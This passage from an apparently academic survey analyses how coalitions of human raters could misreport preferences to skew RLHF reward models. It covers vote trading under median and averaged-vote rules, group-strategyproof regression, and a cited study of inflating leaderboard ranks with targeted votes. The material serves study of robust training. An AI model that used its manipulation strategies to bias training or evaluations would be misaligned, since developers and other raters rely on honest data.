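With w = 1 this is the 20% found above. With w = 2 it is 15%, and with w = 1/3 it is 40%, the whole coalition. If raters compare a with c less often than w = 1/3 implies, the forty raters in the coalition cannot put b first by this method. At w = 1/10, with all forty misreporting, the model still ranks a first, even though b has an average win rate of 0.70 and a has 0.60.

Comparing a and c less often weakens the effect of the false reports but does not reverse it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that an extra win for one output over another can only raise the winner's score, and lower the loser's, relative to every other output. So each false report that c beats a raises b's score relative to a's, however many comparisons the other pairs have. Their proof assumes that each output has its own separate score.

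The comparison with Borda has further limits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The forty's misreport would fail under such a rule, because a would still beat both b and c by 60 to 40. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies of existing outputs can shift the standard fit, and proposes giving them less weight. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds no upper limit on how much average satisfaction RLHF can lose when developers do not draw the pairs independently from a single distribution.

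The closest measurements come from public leaderboards that rank language models by pooled votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about 100,000 votes on 55 models and then simulated extra votes on randomly drawn pairs. The simulated voters followed a simple strategy of choosing a target model whenever it appeared and otherwise choosing the weaker of the two. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this raised models by as many as 15 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they already had more comparisons.

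These results confirm on real data that votes on unrelated pairs can change a target model's rank. But the study assumes that manipulators are outsiders promoting a product, who add votes instead of changing their own. It produces a ranking and trains no policy, and it gives each model its own score, with no shared parameters.

### How a misreport spreads to other prompts

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a false answer about one prompt can change the scores of outputs for another.

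The effect is easiest to calculate for a reward model that scores an output by a weighted sum of its features. Let d be the difference in features between two outputs, and suppose a rater switches one answer to favour the output that d points towards. For a small change, the fitted weights move by approximately

H⁻¹d, where H = Σ σ(1 − σ) vvᵀ.

The sum runs over all comparisons in the data. For each one, v is the difference in features between the two outputs, and σ is the predicted chance that one of them wins. When many comparisons involve a certain kind of difference, H is large in that direction and a single answer has little effect on the fitted model. A coalition therefore has the most leverage over kinds of difference that appear in few honest comparisons.

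Suppose the features are formality and caution. Raters make 1,000 comparisons between outputs that differ by one unit of formality and 20 between outputs that differ by one unit of caution, and they choose the more formal or more cautious output 60% of the time. Both fitted weights are 0.41. Switching six answers from the more formal output to the less formal one lowers the formality weight to 0.38, while switching six from the more cautious output to the less cautious one changes the split from 12–8 to 6–14 and lowers the caution weight to −0.85.

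Now suppose all 20 comparisons on caution concern medicines. The six raters like cautious answers about medicines but find them annoying on every other subject. If they choose the less cautious answers about medicines, the model also becomes less cautious about subjects such as electrical wiring and taxes. The raters then get answers they like less about medicines but may get answers they prefer on many other subjects. A real reward model could limit this effect by learning to treat caution differently by topic, but it would need comparisons on the other topics.

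How much a changed reward alters behaviour also depends on the starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study raters who share a bias towards answers that agree with the user. They show that the policy step changes the frequency of any yes-or-no property of an output by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the property's frequency in the starting model. By the same formula, a coalition would find it hard to promote a kind of answer the starting model almost never gives.

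### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

If a reward model gives each output a separate score and the numbers of comparisons are equal, an output that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It fails for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad class of other convex losses, even if each rater's own preferences fit such a sum and everyone supplies a complete ranking. The same models can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce it.

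A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose two thirds of the raters value an output at its first feature plus four times its second, and the rest value it at the negative of its first feature. Outputs a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and d is nearly a copy of c, at (−0.001, 0.0005). Everyone slightly prefers d to c. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.35 and 0.17, so the model ranks c above d, with rewards of 0 and about −0.0003. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those comparisons largely determine the weights. Ranking c and d wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss because their features are so similar.

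Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that comparisons have more influence when the difference between the options is large or of a common kind. More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem, as the paper proves that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. For reward models that are weighted sums, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences have equal length, but the learned ranking can still contradict majority preferences.

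In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) noted a correctable error in Ge and colleagues' proof. They also measured violations of unanimous and majority preferences on real data with labels from individual raters. Their alternative method produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

All of these failures occur with honest raters, so they do not prove that a coalition can gain by misreporting. They do show that shared weights remove a safeguard. When each output has its own score, a coalition cannot push d below c while everyone reports preferring d. With shared weights, answers about a and b may determine how c and d are ranked, so a group that supplies many of those answers may influence that ranking without ever comparing c with d. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects both unanimous and majority preferences,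 but they did not study whether raters would have reason to answer honestly under it.

### Detecting disagreement between raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments show that labels collected for one purpose can affect how a reward model scores responses for another. They used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels. The raters had not made any agreement. They were following different instructions, and the pooled data didn't record which instructions applied to which comparison.

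The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores. The range should be wide where raters disagree about an output. The estimated share of variation due to hidden context was higher when the two sets of labels were combined than when either was used alone. Developers can then cautiously judge each output by the bottom 1% of its range. With the version that uses a list of scores, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

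This method detects disagreement but cannot show whether it is sincere. In the 100-rater example, the coalition's false answers are identical to those forty honest raters would give if they ranked b first, c second and a last. Judging outputs by their worst scores could also help a coalition. If two of the forty place a last, a loses 2% of its comparisons with c, while b still wins all of its comparisons with c. A model that fits these answers exactly must put a's score at or below c's with at least 2% probability, and must keep b's whole range above c's. The bottom 1% of a's range is then below b's, so two defectors are enough to put b first, compared with 21 under the standard fit. This follows from the definition of the method, and the paper's experiments do not test it.

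## Vote trading across prompts and features

Training a reward model settles many questions at once, such as how often answers cite sources and how cautious they are about medicines. Raters care about some of these questions more than others, so they can trade votes. Each member of a coalition votes against their own view on a question they care little about, in return for help on one they care about more. Combining raters' answers by taking a median of reward estimates or an average of votes stops any single rater from gaining by misreporting, but two raters can still gain by trading.

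### A median of reward estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) describe rater i's true reward function by a list of weights θᵢ, one for each feature of an output. If a policy π produces outputs whose average features are z(π), the rater's payoff is the weighted sum of those averages, θᵢ · z(π).

One simple method is to estimate each rater's weights and train the policy on their sum. The paper gives an example with two raters, whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has features (3/4, 0). If both raters report honestly, a has a total reward of 1 and b has 3/4, so the policy produces a and the first rater's payoff is 1/2. If she pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), the totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the policy switches to b and her payoff rises to 3/4.

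A rater who slightly prefers an unpopular output can claim to strongly value a feature that only this output has, even though nobody, including her, cares about that feature. In the worst case, this one false report reduces everyone's total payoff from nearly the highest possible to almost nothing.

Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k raters can do k times worse than the policy that is best for them as a whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the developer can choose a policy that sets the average level of each feature anywhere in a fixed range, regardless of the other features' levels. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows.

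1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives one estimate of the weights per rater.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that could plausibly have produced that rater's answers.
3. Take one list of weights from every rater's confidence set and find their coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for all possible selections gives a set of candidate medians.
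4. Score each policy by its reward under whichever candidate median is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It discourages policies that look good only because the data say little about them.

The method is approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, misreporting raises rater i's expected payoff by at most a constant times

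κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

which is of order κᵢ√(d/n) if one ignores the logarithm. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κᵢ measures how badly rater i's comparisons cover the features that policies can produce. Formally,

κᵢ = max over π of √(z(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z(π)),

where Σᵢ is the average of vvᵀ over the rater's comparisons and v is the difference in features between the two outputs. Suppose there is one feature, which policies can set between −1 and 1. If the outputs differ by one unit in every comparison, κᵢ is 1. If they differ by one unit in only 4% of comparisons and are otherwise identical, κᵢ is 5, and the bound is five times as large. Raters cannot change κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

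Like the definition of strategyproofness it rests on, the guarantee covers one deviating rater at a time.

### Why a single rater cannot gain

For simplicity, suppose there is so much data that each confidence set shrinks to a point, and that the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The best policy for the median weights sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. If the number of raters is odd and none reports a weight of zero, the raters in effect decide by majority vote whether to set each feature to its maximum or minimum.

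As in any majority vote between two options, a rater cannot gain by voting against her own view, and reporting a larger weight does not change the sign of the median. The policy sets each feature independently, so a rater can never gain on one feature by accepting a loss on another.

With less data, exaggeration can help a rater a little, since a larger reported weight makes it less likely that an estimation error reverses the sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that every dominant strategy still keeps the true sign of each weight, and that their guarantee about total welfare holds when raters use such strategies.

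All of this assumes that features can vary independently. Suppose instead that two features compete, so that the policy can reach only points within distance 1 of (0, 0). For median weights m, the best policy is the point at distance 1 in the direction of m. Suppose one rater has weights (1, 1) and the other two report (0.5, 4) and (3, 4). If she reports honestly, the median is (1, 4) and her payoff is 5/√17, or about 1.21. If she reports 5 on the first feature, the median becomes (3, 4) and her payoff rises to 1.4.

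### Two raters who trade

Now return to independent features and ample data. Let the first feature be how often answers cite sources and the second how often they include worked examples, each from −1 for as rarely as possible to 1 for as often as possible. Three raters have these weights:

- A has (3, −2). She wants citations and mildly dislikes worked examples.
- B has (−2, 3). He wants worked examples and mildly dislikes citations.
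- C has (−2, −2). She wants short answers with neither.

Honest reports give a median of −2 on both features, so the policy is (−1, −1). A and B can agree to report that they like both features, for instance with weights (3, 2) and (2, 3). Both medians are then 2, and the policy moves to (1, 1).

| Who misreports | Policy | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
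| A only, on examples | (−1, 1) | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B only, on citations | (1, −1) | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

No rater gains by misreporting alone. A cannot obtain citations by herself, because B and C both oppose them, and claiming to like worked examples only gives B what he wants at her expense. The same holds for B with the features swapped, and C already has her best possible outcome. But if A and B trade votes, each gains 2. A would gain 5 if she broke the deal while B kept to it.

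Kleine Buening and colleagues do not study coalitions, so this example is calculated from their definitions. It clearly shows a failure of group strategyproofness, even in the weak form. The trade also changes the outcome from the policy with the highest total payoff to the one with the lowest.

As n grows, the most that one rater can gain alone shrinks towards zero, but A and B still gain 2 each, so more data would not prevent the trade. The welfare guarantee for strategic raters does not apply, because A and B each reverse the sign of a weight, which no dominant strategy does. Pessimism would not prevent the trade either, because it has almost no effect once the estimates are precise.

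The club election described earlier has the same structure. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied voters who choose a set of objects and have separable preferences. This means that whether a voter wants one object does not depend on which others are chosen. If every set can be the outcome, the strategyproof rules are exactly those that decide each object by its own vote, in which extra support never hurts the object's chances. Under these rules, a voter acting alone has no incentive to misreport, but two voters can still trade support.

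Economists have studied such exchanges, also known as logrolling, since the 1960s. Casella and Macé (2020) explain in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* that a vote is worth trading only if it is pivotal, meaning it can change the result. A's vote on worked examples is pivotal because B and C disagree about them, and B's vote on citations is pivotal because A and C disagree about those.

The review also connects vote trading to Condorcet winners, which are combinations of decisions that beat every other combination by a majority. If voters decide each issue by majority and have separable preferences, only the combination that honest voting produces can be a Condorcet winner. With A, B and C, there is no Condorcet winner. Majorities prefer (1, 1) to (−1, −1), (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and (1, −1) to (1, 1). Any two of three raters form a majority and can impose any combination, so some pair can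 gain exactly when the honest result loses to another combination.

### Impact vectors and voting by issues

Kleine Buening and colleagues study how to learn weights from noisy answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) mostly set that problem aside in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and ask how to combine the weights once raters have reported them.

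They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. After training, the model faces a stream of queries, each a prompt with two possible outputs, y and y′. Let α be the features of y minus those of y′. A model with weights θ chooses y with probability σ(α · θ). Its impact vector is

ψ(θ) = average over queries of α × (σ(α · θ) − 1/2).

The impact vector ψ measures how far the model's choices shift each feature compared with choosing between the outputs by coin toss. If all queries have α = (4, 0) and the model chooses y 75% of the time, the impact is (1, 0). Rater i's payoff is θᵢ · ψ, so a rater who gives the first feature a weight of 3 gets a payoff of 3. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if their parameters differ.

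Letting the probability of choosing y vary from 0 to 1 on each query gives all the impacts that models can reach or approach. These impacts form a convex shape symmetric around zero. If each query concerns only one feature, the shape is a box, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume for policies.

In what Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues, each query is an issue. Each rater votes +1 if their reported weights favour y and −1 if they favour y′. A rule for that query turns the votes into a number f between −1 and 1, and the model chooses y with probability (1 + f)/2. An extra vote for y must never lower f, and f must be 1 if every rater votes for y and −1 if every rater votes for y′. Different queries can use different rules, such as a majority vote or an average.

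Every rule of this kind is strategyproof. A rater's payoff is half the average, over queries, of f × (α · θᵢ). Each term depends on the rater's report only through one vote, and an honest vote maximises that term. An honest report therefore maximises every term, and so maximises the average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproofness in terms of menus, adapting earlier work on voting. A method is strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect receives their favorite item from a menu of impacts fixed by the other raters' reports. Pairs can escape this guarantee because each rater can enlarge someone else's menu, though not their own. With majority votes on citations and worked examples, A's menu contains only (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) when the others are honest. If B claims to like citations, A's menu grows to include all four combinations.

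### Pooled training as a lottery over raters

If f is the average of the votes, the model acts as a random dictatorship that draws a new rater for each query. Linear preferences are a narrower class than the one Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers, so other strategyproof rules exist, including majority voting by issues.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled training has the same impact as such a lottery if queries in use follow the same distribution as in training and the model chooses between outputs with the probabilities the reward model predicts. This follows from a version of the property behind the Borda count. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of α × (predicted chance of y) equals the average of α × (observed share of answers for y). The predictions may be wrong on individual queries, but the errors cancel in the average that determines the impact. The trained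 model is therefore worth as much to each rater as a system that answers every query by sampling a rater and copying their answer.

When raters' answers are noiseless, so that they always choose the output they prefer, the sampled answers are votes. Pooled training then becomes voting by issues with averaged votes, and no single rater can gain by misreporting.

In the earlier example of 100 raters and three outputs, even one false report that c beats a helped b, because the trained model behaved differently there. When all forty supporters of b misreport, the fitted scores give b a 58% chance against a, up from 40%, but only an 82% chance against c, down from 100%. If the model still chooses between two outputs at a time, with these probabilities, it produces b exactly as often as before, a less often and c more often, so the forty lose by misreporting. In the earlier example, the policy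 chose among all three outputs with β = 0.1 and almost never produced c, so lowering a's score did not hurt the forty.

The guarantee thus applies to a model that reproduces the spread of opinion among raters. A policy step with a small β violates the second condition.

### The same trade with averaged votes

Suppose half of all queries concern citations and half concern worked examples, and the two outputs always differ by four units of the relevant feature. The impact on each feature then runs from −1 to 1, as before. Each feature gets only one vote in favor from the three raters, so the average vote on each is −1/3 and the impact is (−1/3, −1/3). A and B each have a payoff of −1/3, and C has 4/3.

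If A and B trade votes, two of the three votes on each feature are positive, and the impact becomes (1/3, 1/3). A's and B's payoffs each rise from −1/3 to 1/3, while C's falls from 4/3 to −4/3. A's vote for worked examples lowers her payoff by 4/3, but B's vote for citations raises it by 2, for a net gain of 2/3. The total payoff falls from 2/3 to −2/3. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not discuss coalitions, so this too is a calculation from the paper's definitions.

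Averaging votes makes trading easier than majority voting does, because every vote has some effect even when the pair is not pivotal. If A and B were two of k raters with equal influence, each would gain 2/k from the trade whatever the others reported. This gain shrinks as the group grows but is always positive.

Vote trading can also benefit two raters who do not oppose each other. Suppose each query compares two outputs that are one unit apart in a space of two features, with every direction of difference equally likely. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each rater's answers decide half of the queries. If both answer honestly, each gets a payoff of about 0.16. If both answer as though they valued the two features equally, each changes a quarter of their answers and each payoff rises to about 0.23. Both benefit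 because each gives way on queries that matter little to them and gains on queries that matter more.

A small β in the policy step turns averaged votes back into something close to majority votes. In the citation example, honest votes split one to two, so the fitted scores differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to produce either output, the policy produces the minority's preferred output about once in a thousand queries. The payoffs are then almost exactly −1, −1 and 4 before the trade and 1, 1 and −4 after it.

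Whether A and B need to misreport depends on how outputs are paired. Suppose every query instead compares an answer that has both citations and worked examples with one that has neither. A and B honestly prefer the first, since 3 − 2 is positive for each of them, and it wins by two votes to one. This is the same result as after the trade under majority voting, and also under averaged votes if the range of impacts is unchanged.

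Casella and Macé call this kind of bundling an implicit form of vote trading. They also describe Câmara and Eguia's result that someone who can split issues and bundle the parts can get majorities to approve packages that together leave every voter worse off. Suppose each of three voters values their own issue at 3 and the other two issues at −2 each. Each issue fails if voted on separately. A bundle of half of one issue and half of another passes, because the two voters who favor those issues each gain 1.5 and lose 1. If all three such bundles pass, every issue is approved in full and each voter ends up with −1. In preference training, the developer who chooses which outputs to pair has a similar power, even without a coalition of raters.

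### Noisy answers

When raters do not always choose the output they prefer, pooled training is no longer strategyproof, even against a single rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if answers follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, a rater always gains by multiplying all their reported weights by a number greater than 1. A larger multiple is always slightly better, so there is no best misreport.

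In practice the rater would answer as though certain. If she values one output one point above the other, an honest rater in her position chooses it 73% of the time, which adds 0.23 to her payoff compared with a coin toss. Always choosing it adds 0.5. Both figures must be multiplied by her share of the data. She can use this strategy only if she controls the noise in her answers, which she does not if they vary because she misjudges outputs.

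The size of this problem depends on how decisive raters are. The paper bounds the distance between the trained model's impact and that of the noiseless lottery by

A × Σ λᵢ exp(−η mᵢ),

where A is the average length of α, λᵢ is rater i's share of the comparisons, η is the precision with which raters answer and mᵢ is the smallest gap in value that rater i perceives in any query. If η mᵢ is 3 for everyone, raters choose the output they prefer at least 95% of the time and the bound is 5% of A. If every rater finds some query close to a toss-up, the bound is near A. It then reveals nothing, because no impact is longer than A/2.

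Raters therefore have a reason to exaggerate individually because of noise, and to trade votes because their priorities differ. The median of estimates does not prevent trading, but it does address exaggeration, because only the sign of each weight matters once data are plentiful.

### When a trade raises total welfare

The trade between A and B lowers the total payoff because C loses more than A and B together gain. It would raise the total if C's opposition were milder. For example, if C's weights were (−1/2, −1/2), honest reports would still give medians of (−1, −1), with payoffs of −1, −1 and 1 for A, B and C. The trade would change these to 1, 1 and −1, raising the total from −1 to 1.

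In general, a trade that moves some features from −1 to 1 changes the total by twice the sum of all raters' weights on those features. The total rises if that sum is positive, which means majority voting had overruled a minority with stronger preferences.

Vote trading sometimes benefits every rater. Suppose there are three features, and each of three raters gives a different one a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −1. Majorities reject all three features, which leaves each rater with a total of −1. If all three raters report liking every feature, each gets 1. More generally, Casella and Macé show that when n voters have one favourite issue each, everyone prefers approving all the issues if the value of a favourite is more than n − 1 times the loss from someone else's. A rule that resisted every coalition would also have to prevent this joint misreport, unless it already chose the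 better outcome on honest reports.

These totals assume that one unit of payoff means the same for every rater. In a Bradley–Terry model, the unit depends on how consistently a rater answers, because raters who answer more predictably have larger weights. If two raters have the same opinions, the more consistent one therefore counts for more in the total.

Minorities with strong preferences can also undermine the claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues that their policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median weight of a large group as close to its average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, however many raters there are. The policy then minimises a feature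 whose total value is positive. The 40% could reverse this only by finding other raters willing to trade.

Early writers on logrolling hoped that trading would generally correct such results. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that it can instead leave everyone worse off. In their example, three voters decide on six proposals. The table gives the value of each proposal to each voter if it passes. A failed proposal is worth 0.

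| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Honest voting passes all six proposals and gives each voter 2. Voters 2 and 3 then trade: voter 2 helps to defeat X and voter 3 helps to defeat Y. Each gives up 2 to avoid a loss of 4, so both rise to 4, while voter 1 drops to −4. Voters 1 and 2 do the same over W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 over T and V. After all three trades, every proposal has failed and everyone has 0, because each trade raises its two members' totals by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. The same could happen to raters if the six proposals were features and the training method took a median.

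Casella and Macé conclude from several decades of theory that vote trading brings reliable gains only under restrictive assumptions. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) also casts doubt on whether trading makes majority voting respond to how strongly people feel. It adds that voters who must state their preferences to find partners have a reason to lie about them. In the example above, A might tell B that she strongly dislikes worked examples in order to get more in return for supporting them.

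People find profitable vote trades in experiments. Casella and Macé describe a laboratory study by Casella and Palfrey in which participants could trade votes on several proposals. When trading stopped, more than two thirds of the vote allocations were stable, meaning that no group could gain from a further exchange. On average, participants acquired and gave away votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would. But many trades involved votes that could not change any result, so participants were not simply calculating their immediate gains.

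How much raters could gain by trading votes depends on how they disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual weights to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food donation choices, people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences. Raters who differ only in strength would cast identical votes and have nothing to trade. In the trolley problems and the language model data, the latter from 2,387 annotators, people differed in the direction of their preferences, which a trade requires. The researchers did not measure how many pairs of annotators could have traded votes.

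## Learning rules and payments: which ones resist groups

Raters can trade votes because each cares about several things the model does. If each rater cares about only one of the model's predictions, some methods of fitting the model resist manipulation by any coalition. Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile for individual raters in far more situations, but two raters who coordinate can avoid paying.

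### Five scores for one answer

Suppose five raters score the same answer from 0 to 10, and the reward model must learn a single score for it. Their honest scores are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and each rater wants the learned score to be close to their own. A model that minimises the sum of squared errors learns the mean, 5.6. If the top two raters both report 10, the mean rises to 6.2, which both of them prefer. A model that minimises the sum of absolute errors learns the median, which stays at 5. The earlier argument for points on a line shows that no coalition can move the median to its members' advantage.

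### Minimising absolute error

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) showed in *Incentive compatible regression learning* that the median's resistance extends to models with shared parameters. Their motivating example is a search company that hires people to score how well web pages match queries, then trains a ranking function on the pooled scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the car maker's site an unfairly low score so that pages about the big cat rank higher.

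In their basic setting, person i holds one input xᵢ, which is public, and a private value yᵢ, which is the prediction that person wants. The learner chooses a function f from a fixed class to minimise

Σ |f(xᵢ) − value reported by person i|,

and person i wants |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| to be small. The class must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Reward models that are weighted sums of features satisfy this condition.

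When several functions tie for the lowest total error, the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of its predictions. The result fails without a suitable tie-breaking rule. Suppose two raters score an answer 4 and 8, so that every number from 4 to 8 gives the same total error. If the learner took the midpoint, 6, the second rater could raise it to 7 by reporting 10. The smallest-norm rule returns 4 whether the second rater reports 8 or 10.

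With this tie-breaking rule, minimising absolute error is group strategyproof in the strong form, because whenever a joint misreport changes the fitted function, at least one person who misreported is strictly worse off.

Let f be the function fitted to honest reports and g the one fitted after the misreport, and suppose none of the liars is worse off under g. Replacing a report with the prediction it led to does not change an absolute-error fit, so we can assume each liar reported g(xᵢ). Now suppose all predictions move a small step from f towards g. Wherever a liar's prediction moves, it moves towards both the true value and the false report, because otherwise g would be further from the true value than f. The step therefore changes the total error by the same amount on the honest data as on the false data.

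Since f has the lowest error on the honest data, a small step from f towards g cannot reduce the error there, so it cannot reduce the error on the false data either. Total error is convex, so if a small step towards g does not reduce it, going all the way to g does not either. Therefore f fits the false data as well as g does, and by the tie-breaking rule f and g must be the same function.

Exaggeration fails under absolute error because a report's pull on the fit depends only on whether it lies above or below the prediction. A rater who wants a higher score already pulls as hard as possible by reporting honestly. Under squared error, the pull grows with distance. If two people want scores of 2 and 0 for the same answer, a squared-error fit gives 1, and the first person can get exactly 2 by reporting 4. Dekel and colleagues prove that every convex loss that grows faster than any linear function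 has this weakness for some set of true values, unless the model can match any set of reports exactly.

A very flexible reward model with one score per prompt might come close to that exception. It could give every rater the score they want, so nobody would have a reason to misreport. Raters conflict when several score the same answer, or answers the model treats as similar.

### Weights, penalties and resistant hyperplanes

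Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) extended the result in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*. The learner may give some people's errors more weight than others', as long as the weights depend only on the public inputs, and may add any convex penalty, such as the usual penalty on large coefficients. Both changes preserve the strong form of group strategyproofness. For a single score, a penalty can also reproduce Moulin's phantom voters, since adding |f − p| to the total error has the same effect as adding a voter who always reports p.

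For a single score, the 40th percentile is as safe against misreporting as the median. But in regression, the corresponding loss penalises errors in one direction more than in the other, and Chen and colleagues found an example in which this loss lets one person gain by misreporting.

They also studied a different kind of rule, based on a statistical method called the resistant line. In John Tukey's version, the learner sorts people by their input x and divides them into thirds. It then finds the line that makes the median error (the reported value minus the line's prediction) zero in both the left and right thirds. If everyone in the left third had the same input, and so did everyone in the right third, the line would join the medians of those two thirds.

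Chen and colleagues generalised this to inputs with d features, where the model is a hyperplane and the learner needs d + 1 groups of people. For each group, the designer fixes a rank k, and the rule makes the kth smallest error in that group zero. To ensure that exactly one hyperplane does this for every group, the groups must be well separated, meaning that however they are divided into two collections, a flat boundary in the space of inputs can separate one collection from the other.

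Separation also makes the rule group strategyproof. If a misreport changes the hyperplane, the old and new hyperplanes cross, but the crossing cannot run through all d + 1 groups. Every prediction in at least one group therefore moves in the same direction, say upwards. Before the change, at least k people in that group had values at or below their predictions. If none of them had lied, all their values would now be strictly below the new hyperplane, and the group's kth smallest error would be negative instead of zero. So at least one of them lied, and that person's prediction has moved further above the value they wanted.

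An earlier proposal by Perote and Perote-Peña allowed groups whose inputs interleave, but Chen and colleagues found that a person can then gain by misreporting. In one of their examples, the line fitted to honest reports predicts 1 for a person who wants 3. By reporting 1.8, that person raises the prediction to 1.8. For models with three or more dimensions, Chen and colleagues do not know whether a designer can always find separated groups that each contain a reasonable share of the people.

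### A rule that resists individuals but not pairs

People can still gain by colluding when each cares only about their own prediction. Chen and colleagues give an example with two people, whose inputs are x₁ and x₂. The learner draws a line that gives each person the value the other reported. Neither can affect their own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone. But if each reports the value the other wants, both get the prediction they want.

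A rule is impartial if no person's report affects the model's prediction for that person. Impartial rules exist for any number of people, but Chen and colleagues show that when the model is a line and all inputs are different, the only ones that resist manipulation by groups are those that ignore the reports. The other impartial rules resist manipulation by individuals but not by groups. This is possible only because linear regression, unlike the choice of a single score, does not satisfy sequential inclusion.

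### What resistance costs in accuracy

Developers often judge a fit by its squared error, but the least-squares fit is manipulable. Chen and colleagues proved that for some sets of inputs with at least four people, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a squared error less than twice the minimum.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model has d free coefficients, the best worst-case guarantee for a strategyproof rule is d + 1 times the minimum squared error. A weighted absolute-error fit achieves this guarantee and is also group strategyproof. Each person's weight is the square root of their leverage, which measures how strongly the model can move that person's prediction. The ratio is 2 for a single score, where d is 1, and 1,001 for a reward model with 1,000 coefficients.

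The typical increase in error can be much smaller. For the five scores above, the squared error is 35 around the median and 33.2 around the mean, a difference of about 5%.

Huang and colleagues also show that randomisation can keep the ratio below 2 for any number of coefficients, if people care about their expected absolute error. For a single score, the rule returns the mean half the time and a randomly drawn score otherwise, and its ratio is 1.5. But their guarantee against misreporting covers only individuals, and the rule fails the strong form of group strategyproofness. With the five scores above, the rater whose true score is 8 can report 9 and still have an expected error of 2.6, while the expected error of the rater at 9 falls from 3.4 to 3.2.

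If developers keep squared error, raters may all exaggerate independently. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) studies the resulting equilibria, which are sets of reports where no rater can gain by changing only their own. When reports have fixed limits, an equilibrium always exists and every equilibrium gives the same fit. Some strategyproof rule would produce the same fit from honest reports.

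In the five-score example, the raters at 2 and 4 report 0, those at 8 and 9 report 10, and the rater at 5 reports honestly. The mean is then 5, the same as the median. The top two raters cannot exaggerate further together, because both already report the maximum. But even for a single score, the squared error at such an equilibrium can exceed the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of raters.

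People seem to respond to these incentives. In a laboratory study cited by Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line.

### Numeric labels and comparisons

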